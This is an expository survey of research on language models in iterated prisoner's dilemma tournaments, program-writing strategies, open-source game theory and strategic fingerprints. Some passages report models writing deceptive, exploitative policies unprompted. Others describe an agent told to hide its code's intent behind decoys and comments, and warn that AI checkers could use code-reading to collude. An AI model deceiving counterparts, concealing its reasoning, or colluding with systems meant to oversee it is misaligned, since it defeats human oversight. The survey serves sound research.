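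### Memory, reasoning and the written explanations

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models do more than repeat memorized material, because matches between language models are new. They add that the models played in different styles although they were presumably trained on the same work on the prisoner's dilemma.

Neither point rules out that a model is playing from memory. A player can use tit-for-tat against an opponent it has never met, because the rule requires only the opponent's last move. Developers also train their models differently after pretraining, which could give each model a different habit without any new reasoning during the match.

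Pal and colleagues tested this more directly. The literature covers strategies that look back one round far more than those that look back two, so a model that relies on recalling it should do worse on the second kind. The researchers checked whether each strategy was a "partner", meaning that it always cooperates with its own copy and that no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against that copy. For very long matches, all five models produced partners when the strategies looked back one round, and three did when they looked back two. This fits some reliance on recall, though the three successes with less-studied strategies suggest that recall doesn't fully explain the results.

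Payne and Alloui-Cros also studied the models' written explanations. They took a random tenth, about 3,200, and had two language models label each one for whether it mentioned how long the match might last and whether it discussed the opponent's likely strategy. Google's models mentioned the match's length in about 95% of explanations and OpenAI's in 76%, and both discussed the opponent in about three quarters.

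The two labelling models agreed on 84% of the labels for match length and 87% of the labels for the opponent. One counted only an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reaction to the opponent's moves. One labeller was Claude 3 Haiku, which had also played in the last tournament.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model arrives at its move by writing the explanation. The explanation comes before the letter that gives the move, so it can influence the choice, and its content is correlated with the move. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models defected 76% of the time when their explanation discussed the opponent, and never in the roughly 23 cases when it did not.

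The same figures could appear if the model chose its move first and explained it afterwards. An explanation for retaliating would naturally mention the opponent's defection, while an explanation for cooperating could discuss long-term benefits instead.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's most interesting evidence comes from a mistake by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the tournament with a 75% termination probability, the model almost always defected. Among the 146 labelled explanations in which it mentioned the length of the match, it cooperated only once, when it put the expected length at 4 rounds instead of the correct 1.33. Four rounds would be right if the chance of ending were 25%, so the model probably confused the chance of ending with the chance of continuing. Cooperation makes sense with an expected four rounds to come, and the wrong number seems to have led to the unusual move.

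This is suggestive, but it is a single case, and the explanation also recites a lot of familiar material. It names tit-for-tat and praises it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, much as Axelrod did. The model might have already been inclined to open with tit-for-tat and produced a number to match.

In another case, GPT-4o mini cooperated right after a defection, giving the false explanation that both players had cooperated throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros also take this as evidence that the explanation shapes the move. But a misreading of the history could have caused both the explanation and the move.

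Researchers have to remove or change a model's explanation to find out what it contributes. When Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter and no explanation, the models still played coherently. GPT-4o, which writes out no reasoning unless prompted to, cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and defected otherwise, in all 50 trials of each question. This amounts to grim trigger. A model can evidently play a sensible strategy without writing out reasons, which weakens the claim that it decides by writing them.

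*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) has stronger evidence that reasoning matters, at least for a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The model, an open DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies.

After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which strategy it would attribute to the opponent and which move it would choose. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the rest of the text. The model's belief about the opponent settled well before its choice of move. The belief was typically final 29% of the way through the text against always defect and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while the move was final at about 98%. For all five opponents, shifts in belief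 predicted later shifts in the move better than the reverse.

More reasoning did not always help. In 95% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ended with the wrong idea of its opponent, it had earlier held the right one and abandoned it after further reasoning.

The model's written reasoning was also incomplete. In one round, the researchers could read the word "exploit" from the model's internal activity 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it appeared in the reasoning. It is uncertain how far this result applies to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote only a short paragraph per move in their tournaments.

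## Tournaments in which the model writes its strategy as a program

A 1,000-round match between two language models takes 2,000 calls if the models choose every move. Willis and colleagues instead asked models for complete strategies, turned these into programs and let the programs play. They did this partly to reduce the number of calls and partly because Caoyun Fan and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models choosing one move at a time can miss very simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies their last move. Willis and colleagues suspected that models read long lists of moves badly because developers don't train them for it, and that models would do better at planning a whole strategy.

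### From a disposition to a program

Producing a program takes four steps:

1. The researchers explain the game to a model and ask for a strategy with one of three dispositions: aggressive, cooperative or neutral.
2. The model describes its strategy in prose.
3. A converter, which is also a language model, rewrites the description as a function in the programming language Python. The function receives the history of the match and returns either cooperate or defect.
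4. The researchers read the code and repair or reject it if it doesn't work.

Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert every strategy into code, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that they could compare the models' strategies and not their coding. When a program had a bug, they fixed it by hand if they could tell what the model had meant. Otherwise they deleted the program and generated another. They also checked that the code was safe to run, which would have been impractical if models had kept writing new programs during play.

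GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies for each of three dispositions under each of three prompt styles, which made 75 programs per model and style and 450 in all. The researchers used the Axelrod library to run round-robin tournaments within each set of 75 programs, with 1,000 rounds per match.

In their 2026 study of 512 simulated users, Willis and colleagues had the model describe its strategy in prose first, rather than write the code directly, for two reasons. The model settles on a strategy before it deals with the mechanics of coding, so the result depends less on programming skill. People can also read the description before they use the program.

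### Three ways of asking

The prompt styles differ in what the model does before conversion.

| Style | The model's task |
|---|---|
| Default | Read the rules of the game and write a strategy |
| Refine | Write a strategy as in Default, list its weaknesses, then rewrite it |
| Prose | Write a strategy for a real-world situation with the same incentives, then read the rules of the game and adapt the strategy to them |

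For the Prose style, Willis and colleagues wrote four scenarios without game theory vocabulary, including a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, in the hope that the models would reason differently. The strategies still resembled those from game theory, and the researchers concluded that the models had recognised the structure of the situation and applied strategies they already knew. The evidence for this is limited, because the model gets the rules of the game in the second step and could have introduced a textbook strategy then.

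In the first version of one scenario, two academic researchers could share their findings with each other or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Willis and colleagues moved the scenario from academic science to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. Claude's willingness to write an aggressive strategy therefore depended on the setting, even though the incentives were similar. The tournaments don't measure this because a refusal produces no program to compare.

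The style also affects how much the 25 programs differ from one another. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reran the experiment with four newer models and sorted the programs of each disposition into ten groups by how often they cooperated. He then calculated the entropy of this distribution, which is 0 if all the programs fall into one group and about 2.3 if they spread evenly over all ten. Average entropy ranged across models from 0.20 to 0.65 in the Default style and from 0.57 to 1.35 in the Prose style. Asking a model for 25 strategies in the Default style can thus produce 25 programs that cooperate about equally often.

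### An example

The code for both Willis studies is public, and the 2026 paper prints several programs in full. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the simplest of these when the researchers asked for an altruistic strategy. It is also the most typical of Claude's group-minded programs for the public goods game. In that game, each player either keeps a sum of money or cooperates by paying it into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally among all the players.

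The program cooperates in the first round. After that, it calculates what share of its opponents cooperated in the previous round and looks up its own chance of cooperating:

| Opponents who cooperated in the previous round | Chance that the program cooperates |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 70% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 40% |
| Less than 10% | 25% |

With a single opponent, the share can only be 0% or 100%, so the two middle rows never apply. The program then cooperates after the opponent cooperates and has a 25% chance of cooperating after the opponent defects, which makes it a version of generous tit-for-tat.

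The program uses only its opponents' moves from the previous round. Because it ignores the number of rounds left, it will cooperate in the last round if its opponents have just cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma against always defect, it would cooperate in a quarter of the rounds and average 0.75 points per round, while the defector would average 2. Against a copy of itself, it would earn 3 points every round.

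Claude's most typical selfish program for the same game defects in the first two rounds and in the last. In between, it can cooperate only if at least two opponents cooperated in the previous round. A two-player match has only one opponent, so the program would always defect there.

### Did the programs behave as requested?

Willis and colleagues checked the dispositions by letting all 75 programs in a set play each other and counting how often each kind cooperated. These are the results for the Default style without noise:

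| Model and disposition | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 16% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neutral | 17% | 99% | 99% |

The aggressive programs cooperated far less than the others and usually opened by defecting. Cooperative and neutral programs were nearly the same. Most of them cooperated in the first round and then played roughly like tit-for-tat.

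Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either can't tell the two dispositions apart in this game or lean towards cooperation even when told to be neutral, perhaps because of how developers fine-tune them. A model with no instruction to be kind might also choose to reciprocate because it is a sensible way to score well in a 1,000-round match.

The two models' aggressive programs differed in how much they gained. Two players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects, and then by 5 points, so the gap in payoff per round is five times the gap in how often they cooperate. When GPT-4o's aggressive programs met its neutral ones, the aggressive programs cooperated 28% of the time and earned 2.26 points per round, while the neutral programs cooperated 42% of the time and earned 1.55. Tit-for-tat can fall behind by at most 5 points in a whole match, or 0.005 per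 round over 1,000 rounds, so some of GPT-4o's neutral programs must forgive much more readily than tit-for-tat does.

Claude's aggressive programs exploited almost none of their opponents. Against cooperative programs they earned 1.42 points per round and their opponents 1.41, less than half of what cooperative programs earned against each other. They defected, their opponents retaliated, and both sides stayed close to mutual defection. Some of Claude's aggressive programs tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection, which may be why they cooperated most often with each other.

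Unlike GPT-4o's strategies, Claude's often compared their own running score with the opponent's. A strategy designed never to fall behind is likely to do badly in this game, since a player can earn close to 3 points per round while trailing slightly in every match.

Zúñiga Bolívar found the same split between aggressive programs and the rest in his newer models, but how often the aggressive programs cooperated varied widely by model. Against cooperative programs, they cooperated in about 3% of rounds when written by GPT-5.4 Mini, 9% by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cooperative programs cooperated almost exactly as often in return, so the aggressive ones barely outscored them. GPT-5.4 Mini was also the only model whose neutral programs were clearly less cooperative than its cooperative ones. Its neutral programs cooperated with each other in 88%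 of rounds.

### Playing against hand-written strategies

In the Moran process run by Willis and colleagues, each player has only a disposition and draws one of the 25 programs of that kind before every match. They call such a player an attitude-agent. It represents a user who has a general approach and gets a new strategy for each encounter. The random draw also keeps selection from favouring individual programs. If each agent kept one program, an unusually good one could spread through the population and make its whole disposition look successful. With random draws, a disposition's success depends on its average result, and any two dispositions have 625 possible pairings of programs.

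The researchers entered one agent of each attitude in a tournament with 11 well-known hand-written strategies, including tit-for-tat and the random player, taken from a 1996 tournament by Bruno Beaufils and colleagues. They repeated the tournament 200 times for each model. The cooperative and neutral agents did well, and the aggressive agents did poorly.

Willis and colleagues caution that the aggressive programs might do better against other opponents. Their results support the more modest conclusion that the models are better at writing cooperative strategies than aggressive ones. The attitude-agents' scores also varied more than those of most hand-written strategies, because some of the 25 programs in a set were much better than others.

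The prompt style made a difference here too. When the researchers repeated the tournament with GPT-4o's Refine programs, the aggressive agent did much better, largely because criticising and rewriting its strategies had mostly made them more cooperative. In matches between GPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative programs, the aggressive side's payoff rose from 2.09 points per round in the Default style to 2.57 in the Refine style, and the cooperative side's from 1.55 to 2.53.

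### Writing a strategy compared with choosing every move

A round-robin tournament among 75 programs has 2,775 matches and 5.55 million moves. If a language model chose each move, the tournament would need more than 170 times as many calls as Payne and Alloui-Cros used in their seven tournaments. Writing a program takes two to four calls, depending on the prompt style, so each model needed about 675 calls to write all its programs, not counting replacements. Further matches take almost no compute, so the researchers could run each tournament 20 times.

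A program can also count the defections in 900 rounds without error. GPT-4o mini, in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, overlooked a defection that had just happened. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), a short conference paper on the same experiment, reports that many of the programs contain functions that correctly detect simple repeating patterns up to a fixed length. Models had missed such patterns when choosing single moves.

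People can inspect a program before they use it, which can reveal more than the model's description does. According to a comment in GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical group-minded program for the public goods game, the program defects when cooperation falls below a minimum and resumes cooperating once it recovers. The minimum is half of all players, including the program itself. In a two-player match, its own cooperation meets that minimum, so without noise it would never defect, whatever the opponent did, though a reader who trusted the comment would expect it to retaliate. The code also loops through earlier rounds to count how long cooperation has been too low, but uses only whether it was too low in the latest round.

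Researchers can also test a program on every situation it might face. For the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues ran each program 30 times on each of the 5,461 histories that its opponents' play can produce in a four-player game of seven rounds. Doing this with a model that chooses every move would take far more calls than most researchers could afford.

The main drawback is that the model does no new reasoning during a match. Willis and colleagues point out that their programs still adapt, because each move can depend on everything that has happened so far. A program goes wrong only when the match reaches a situation that the model did not plan for well.

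GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical selfish program defects in the first round and cooperates only after at least half of its opponents have cooperated twice in a row. After two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half cooperate, it defects for the rest of the match. Against this program, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and copies the program's defections in the second and third, so the program defects permanently from the fourth round on. Both players earn barely more than 1 point per round. A single cooperative move would have brought tit-for-tat back to cooperation. A model choosing each move itself might have recognised tit-for-tat and tried cooperating, although earlier tournaments show that models often misjudge their opponents.

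A model that explains every move leaves a record of how its reasoning changed during a match, whereas a program comes with a single description, which the model wrote before the program played any opponent.

Coding ability can also affect the results. In 2025, Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o convert both models' prose strategies into programs. This removed differences in coding skill, but GPT-4o's choices could still change a strategy. If Claude's prose recommended forgiving an opponent now and then, for example, GPT-4o would have to decide how often. In the later studies, each model converted its own prose, so no model had to interpret another's ideas, but a model that codes badly may then appear to have a bad strategy. In 2026, Willis and colleagues kept programs with faulty logic as long as they ran, because they wanted to measure what the models produce.

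Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that his comparison of developers can't separate a model's strategic tendencies from its skill at conversion. He suggests repeating the experiment with the same converter for all models.

Repeating a tournament does not make up for having few programs. When a model chooses every move, each match produces new behaviour, so more matches give more information about the model. When it writes programs instead, the information about its tendencies comes only from the 25 strategies it wrote for each disposition, and an unusual one makes up 4% of the set in every repetition. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each setting 500 times, which made his estimates precise for the programs he had, but he generated only one set of 75 for each model and prompt style. He therefore limits his conclusions to those sets, since a second request to the same model could have produced programs that play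 differently.

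## Programs that are revised after each tournament or read by their opponents

The programs in the Willis studies stayed the same after a model wrote them. Other researchers let the model see how its program did, rewrite it and play again. Some also let each program read its opponent's code.

### Revising against a Hall of Fame

*Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, a workshop paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a loop with three steps:

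1. A language model writes a complete policy, a Python program that chooses every move in a game.
2. The policy competes against a "Hall of Fame", a changing collection of earlier policies.
3. The model studies the results and writes a variant intended to score higher, which starts the loop again.

Keeping old opponents in a Hall of Fame prevents the model from cycling through the same strategies. If it only had to beat the latest policy, it could respond to always-cooperate with always-defect, respond to that with a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat, drift back to always-cooperate once nobody defected, and start over. With the old opponents still in play, a policy that repeats an old weakness loses points.

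Across five language models and several random seeds, the loop consistently produced cooperative policies that beat standard reciprocal algorithms, the family that includes tit-for-tat. Beating these algorithms is a fairly weak test, since many optimised strategies had already beaten tit-for-tat in Knight and colleagues' enlarged tournament.

The models also wrote deceptive policies unprompted. These policies first disguised themselves, then induced the opponent to respond favorably, and finally exploited that response for a payoff. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, such a program might cooperate until a forgiving opponent is cooperating steadily, then defect as often as it can without provoking retaliation.

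### Why reading the opponent's code changes the game

The case for defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma assumes that your choice can't affect the other player's. If both players submit programs that can read each other before moving, changing your program can change your opponent's move.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the simplest example, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate and score 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces a defector and scores at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by replacing only their own program. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

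Tennenholtz's program is brittle. One extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect, even if the two programs would otherwise behave identically. A better program would cooperate if the opponent's code would cooperate with it, however the opponent had written it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a program of this kind called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. With the usual payoffs, one round goes like this:

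| Opponent's program | Does DupocBot find a proof? | DupocBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | No | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate unless there is proof that the opponent defects | No | 5 | 0 |

The third row is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. If the copies ran each other's code to find out, neither would ever finish. Searching for a proof avoids this problem because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

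If the statement "both copies cooperate" had a short enough proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this from the code, so the statement does have a proof, and both copies cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this argument holds as long as the maximum proof length is large enough.

No opponent can score more than 3 against DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate in return. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the players may still end up defecting. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because no program can score more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

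Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among eight programs, including DupocBot, always cooperate, always defect and a version of tit-for-tat. They used replicator dynamics, the same selection rule as Tewolde and colleagues. Every simulated population reached full cooperation, usually with a mixture of DupocBot, always cooperate and tit-for-tat.

They then gave the programs only partial information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the exact program). When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable opponent, no population reached full cooperation at an information level of 0.47, but every population did at 0.48. The researchers see such cooperation as a possible danger because AI systems meant to check each other could use it to collude.

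### Reading code in practice

DupocBot's proof search would take far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do without running them. Programs that have to run need cruder ways to read an opponent. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three did not use it and played randomly.

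Glass replaced the programs with short written descriptions and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, interpret them. In each encounter, one player either shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it, and the model decides by applying that player's strategy to the text of the other's. The roles then reverse. The winning strategy shared only with those that would share with it. It received a share from eight of the nine strategies, including its own copy. The strategy that always shared received a share from five, and the one that always took everything received a share from one.

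The winning rule is circular when it plays against itself, since sharing and taking are both consistent with it. The language model chose to share. Cooperation also required little sacrifice, because with a sum of 60, a player gained about five times as much by receiving a share as it gave up by giving one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read strategies written as code. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and class names, and 84% when they had also made every other name in the code meaningless.

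A player can't learn enough about its opponent from ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would all play those rounds the same way, but only always cooperate can be exploited without retaliation.

### Models that read and rewrite

For their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, play each other over ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, each agent wrote a new program, first in prose and then in code, and the two programs played a ten-round match. They repeated this ten times for each pairing of agents.

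Before writing a new program, an agent saw the full record of earlier meta-rounds and its opponent's previous program. During the match, the new program received the opponent's current code as text and could search it for clues.

Each agent had one of three dispositions. All three were told to maximise their own final score, with these differences:

| Disposition | Further instructions |
|---|---|
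| Payoff-maximising | Be efficient and strategic, and defend your score |
| Cooperative | Be as cooperative as possible, don't deceive or harm the opponent, and defend your score if necessary |
| Deceptive | Consider misleading the opponent where it helps, including through the logic or presentation of the code |

They played the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but collecting one of the other player's colour also costs that player 2 points. If both players take only their own colour, each earns 1 point per coin. If both take the two colours equally often, half of each player's coins cost the other 2 points, so both score zero on average.

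Agents of every type generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. The payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Payoff-maximising agents were strongest in the Coin Game, but results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing.

GPT-4o then compared each program with the opponent's previous one and labelled how the agent had responded. Cooperative agents mostly wrote counter-measures, or defences against something in the opponent's program, and were the main users of direct imitation. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Payoff-maximising agents mixed exploitation with counter-measures.

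From the second meta-round on, GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of responses as independent of the opponent's previous program. This is partly because the prompt told agents to begin by analysing that program. GPT-4o also saw the agents' written plans, so it could find a link to the opponent's code even if the final program barely reflected that code.

Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first meta-round, when the agents had no earlier program to study. After that, the agents mostly read the code themselves between matches, and their programs responded to moves. The programs grew more complex in the Coin Game, apart from a slight drop in complexity at the end. They grew simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

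This is a little surprising, because the agents knew that matches had ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a program that defects only in round ten scores 32 points instead of 30. The opponent could read that program and defect from round nine in its next version, and later versions could defect earlier still, back to the first round. Ten meta-rounds would be enough for much of this unravelling, but it evidently did not go that far.

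### A deceptive program that lost its disguise

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full one deceptive agent's plan and program from the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game. The agent noticed that its opponent's code always moved towards a coin by a fixed rule. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and comments describing an ordinary greedy rule.

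The finished program has no comments, because the prompt for the coding step forbade them. The decoy is also missing. The program is short, and a reader can see that it tries each move.

The program also seems to pass the two coins in the wrong order when it predicts the opponent's reply, so its prediction has the opponent chasing the wrong coin. It picks the move that gives it the largest lead, although the agent's instructions were to maximise its own score. Taking the opponent's coin earns no more than taking its own, so the program would harm the opponent for no extra points.

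### Which dispositions last

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated each disposition's average payoff against every other and applied replicator dynamics to see which would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on its starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to write.

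The calculation keeps the payoffs fixed while the population changes. Agents that kept rewriting their programs would adapt to whichever disposition had become common, so a population that is stable in the calculation might not be stable in practice.

In a separate test, they asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with programs similar to themselves. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. This cooperation is hard to attribute to code reading, because the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat when the code was unclear. Two programs that did only that would cooperate throughout.

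### Directed improvement

A model that rewrites its program after seeing the results makes changes meant to raise its score, so a losing player can improve without being replaced. Under most of the selection rules described earlier, a strategy that does badly either dies out or survives without improving.

In *CATArena* (2025), coding agents compete in repeated tournaments. In one poker example, an agent read the standings, where its program had 10 wins and the leaders had 35 and 30, and then rewrote the program to choose opening hands better and model its opponents more fully. In *CodeClash* (2025), agents also edit their programs between rounds, but their only new information is the log of the last competition, and they remember only what they have written in their own files.

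Programs revised by a language model can improve much faster than programs changed by random mutation, but it is harder to tell whether competition caused the improvement. A model asked to reconsider its work may improve it without seeing any match results, as GPT-4o did in the Refine style that Willis and colleagues used. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not include agents that rewrote their programs without seeing the opponent or the results, so it is unclear how much of the move towards tit-for-tat came from competition.

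The effect of revision also depends on the opponents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model repeatedly revises a policy that every player in the game then uses. A policy that exploits others gains little there because it plays only against copies of itself, so revision should favour cooperation more than in a mixed field. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the model reads a particular opponent's code and repeatedly refines its own as a best response.

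A best reply can become useless as soon as the opponent changes too. The Coin Game agent had this difficulty because it designed its look-ahead for the opponent's previous program while the opponent was writing a new one. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises most systems that evolve programs with language models for treating the task as a fixed problem to optimise. It instead studies Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory.

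## Strategic fingerprints of different developers' models

Two entrants can earn the same score while playing quite differently. To describe how a player plays, researchers use a strategic fingerprint, which in its usual form consists of four numbers. Each number is the share of rounds in which the player cooperates after one particular outcome of the previous round:

- mutual cooperation
- being exploited (the player cooperated and the opponent defected)
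- exploiting (the player defected and the opponent cooperated)
- mutual defection

### Working out a fingerprint

Take an invented match of 11 rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C |

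Rounds 1, 2, 5 and 10 were mutual cooperation, and the player cooperated in the round after each. The opponent exploited the player in rounds 3, 6 and 7, and the player cooperated in the following round only after round 6. The player exploited the opponent in round 4, then cooperated in round 5. Rounds 8 and 9 were mutual defection, and the player cooperated after round 9 but not after round 8. Its fingerprint, the rate at which it cooperated after each of these four outcomes, is therefore 100%, 33%, 100% and 50%.

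The 100% figure after exploiting the opponent is based on a single round. Real fingerprints have the same weakness when a player rarely defects, because researchers then have few such rounds to measure.

Most classic strategies have simple fingerprints:

| Strategy | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
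| Generous tit-for-tat | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forgiver | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Forgiver, which has not come up before, defects only in the round after an opponent exploits it.

### Three models in one tournament

In the last of their seven tournaments, Payne and Alloui-Cros had models from three developers compete against each other, with a termination probability of 10%. The only other entrants were the Bayesian player and the random player.

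| Entrant | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Bayesian player | 99.6% | 3.6% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

All three language models almost always kept up mutual cooperation, so nearly all the differences between them appeared after a defection. Claude 3 Haiku usually went back to cooperating, whichever side had defected. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept defecting, even against an opponent that had just cooperated.

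These differences greatly affect how long cooperation takes to recover after a defection. Suppose two copies of the same model play each other, one defects, and each copy's next move depends only on the previous round. With the percentages above, two copies of Claude 3 Haiku would take about 3 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, two copies of GPT-4o mini about 12, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash about 49. Matches in this tournament averaged about ten rounds, so after a defection, two Gemini copies would usually not return to mutual cooperation before the match ended.

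The three columns that separate the models come from a small part of the data, because the models cooperated in 92.5% to 95.8% of all their moves. The numbers also depend on the opponents. In the ordinary tournament with the same termination probability, where most players were classic strategies, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of the rounds in which an opponent exploited it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash after 3.4%. Both figures roughly tripled in the all-model tournament.

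Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to the models adapting to opponents that could reciprocate. It could also come from how the fingerprint groups rounds. A model that forgives a first defection but not a fifth will look more forgiving in a tournament where defections are isolated, even if its rule never changes. Still, the two models ranked in the same order in both tournaments.

### Asking for the fingerprint directly

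When Pal and colleagues asked models directly for their moves, opponents could not influence the answers. Their version of the fingerprint adds a fifth number, the model's chance of cooperating in the first round.

| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
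| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Claude Sonnet 4 played exactly the Forgiver strategy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro played an inconsistent version of win-stay, lose-shift. GPT-5 fell between the two. These strategies differ only in what a player does after defecting against a cooperator, and in that situation GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 trials.

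As in the all-model tournament, every model kept up mutual cooperation, and they differed in how they responded to a defection. But the developers' reputations did not hold here. Claude 3 Haiku usually cooperated after an opponent exploited it, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4o mini was fairly forgiving, but GPT-4o was the least forgiving of the five and never cooperated again after any defection.

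The two studies used different models and different prompts. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence like this to their prompt, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched almost completely to the always-defect strategy. A fingerprint therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

### A fingerprint with 5,461 numbers

Willis and colleagues (2026) built a much fuller fingerprint by testing programs on every history that their opponents' play could produce. They examined 9,216 programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half under group-minded instructions and half under selfish ones.

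In their four-player games, a program receives only the number of its three opponents that cooperated in each round, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461. The fingerprint records how often the program cooperates after each history.

To compare fingerprints of this size, Willis and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of data points differ most. Two directions covered 70% of the variation among the programs:

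- The first, with 61.2%, roughly tracks how often a program cooperates overall. Always defect lies at one end and always cooperate at the other.
- The second, with 9.2%, tracks what a program responds to. Programs that cooperate after their opponents have cooperated lie towards one end, and programs that cooperate after their opponents have defected lie towards the other.

The first direction mostly reflects the final round, since 75% of the histories (4,096 of 5,461) lead up to it. A selfish program that cooperates for six rounds and then defects looks almost like one that always defects. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated far more than those of the other two models in every round except the last, yet all three sets had similar positions on the first direction.

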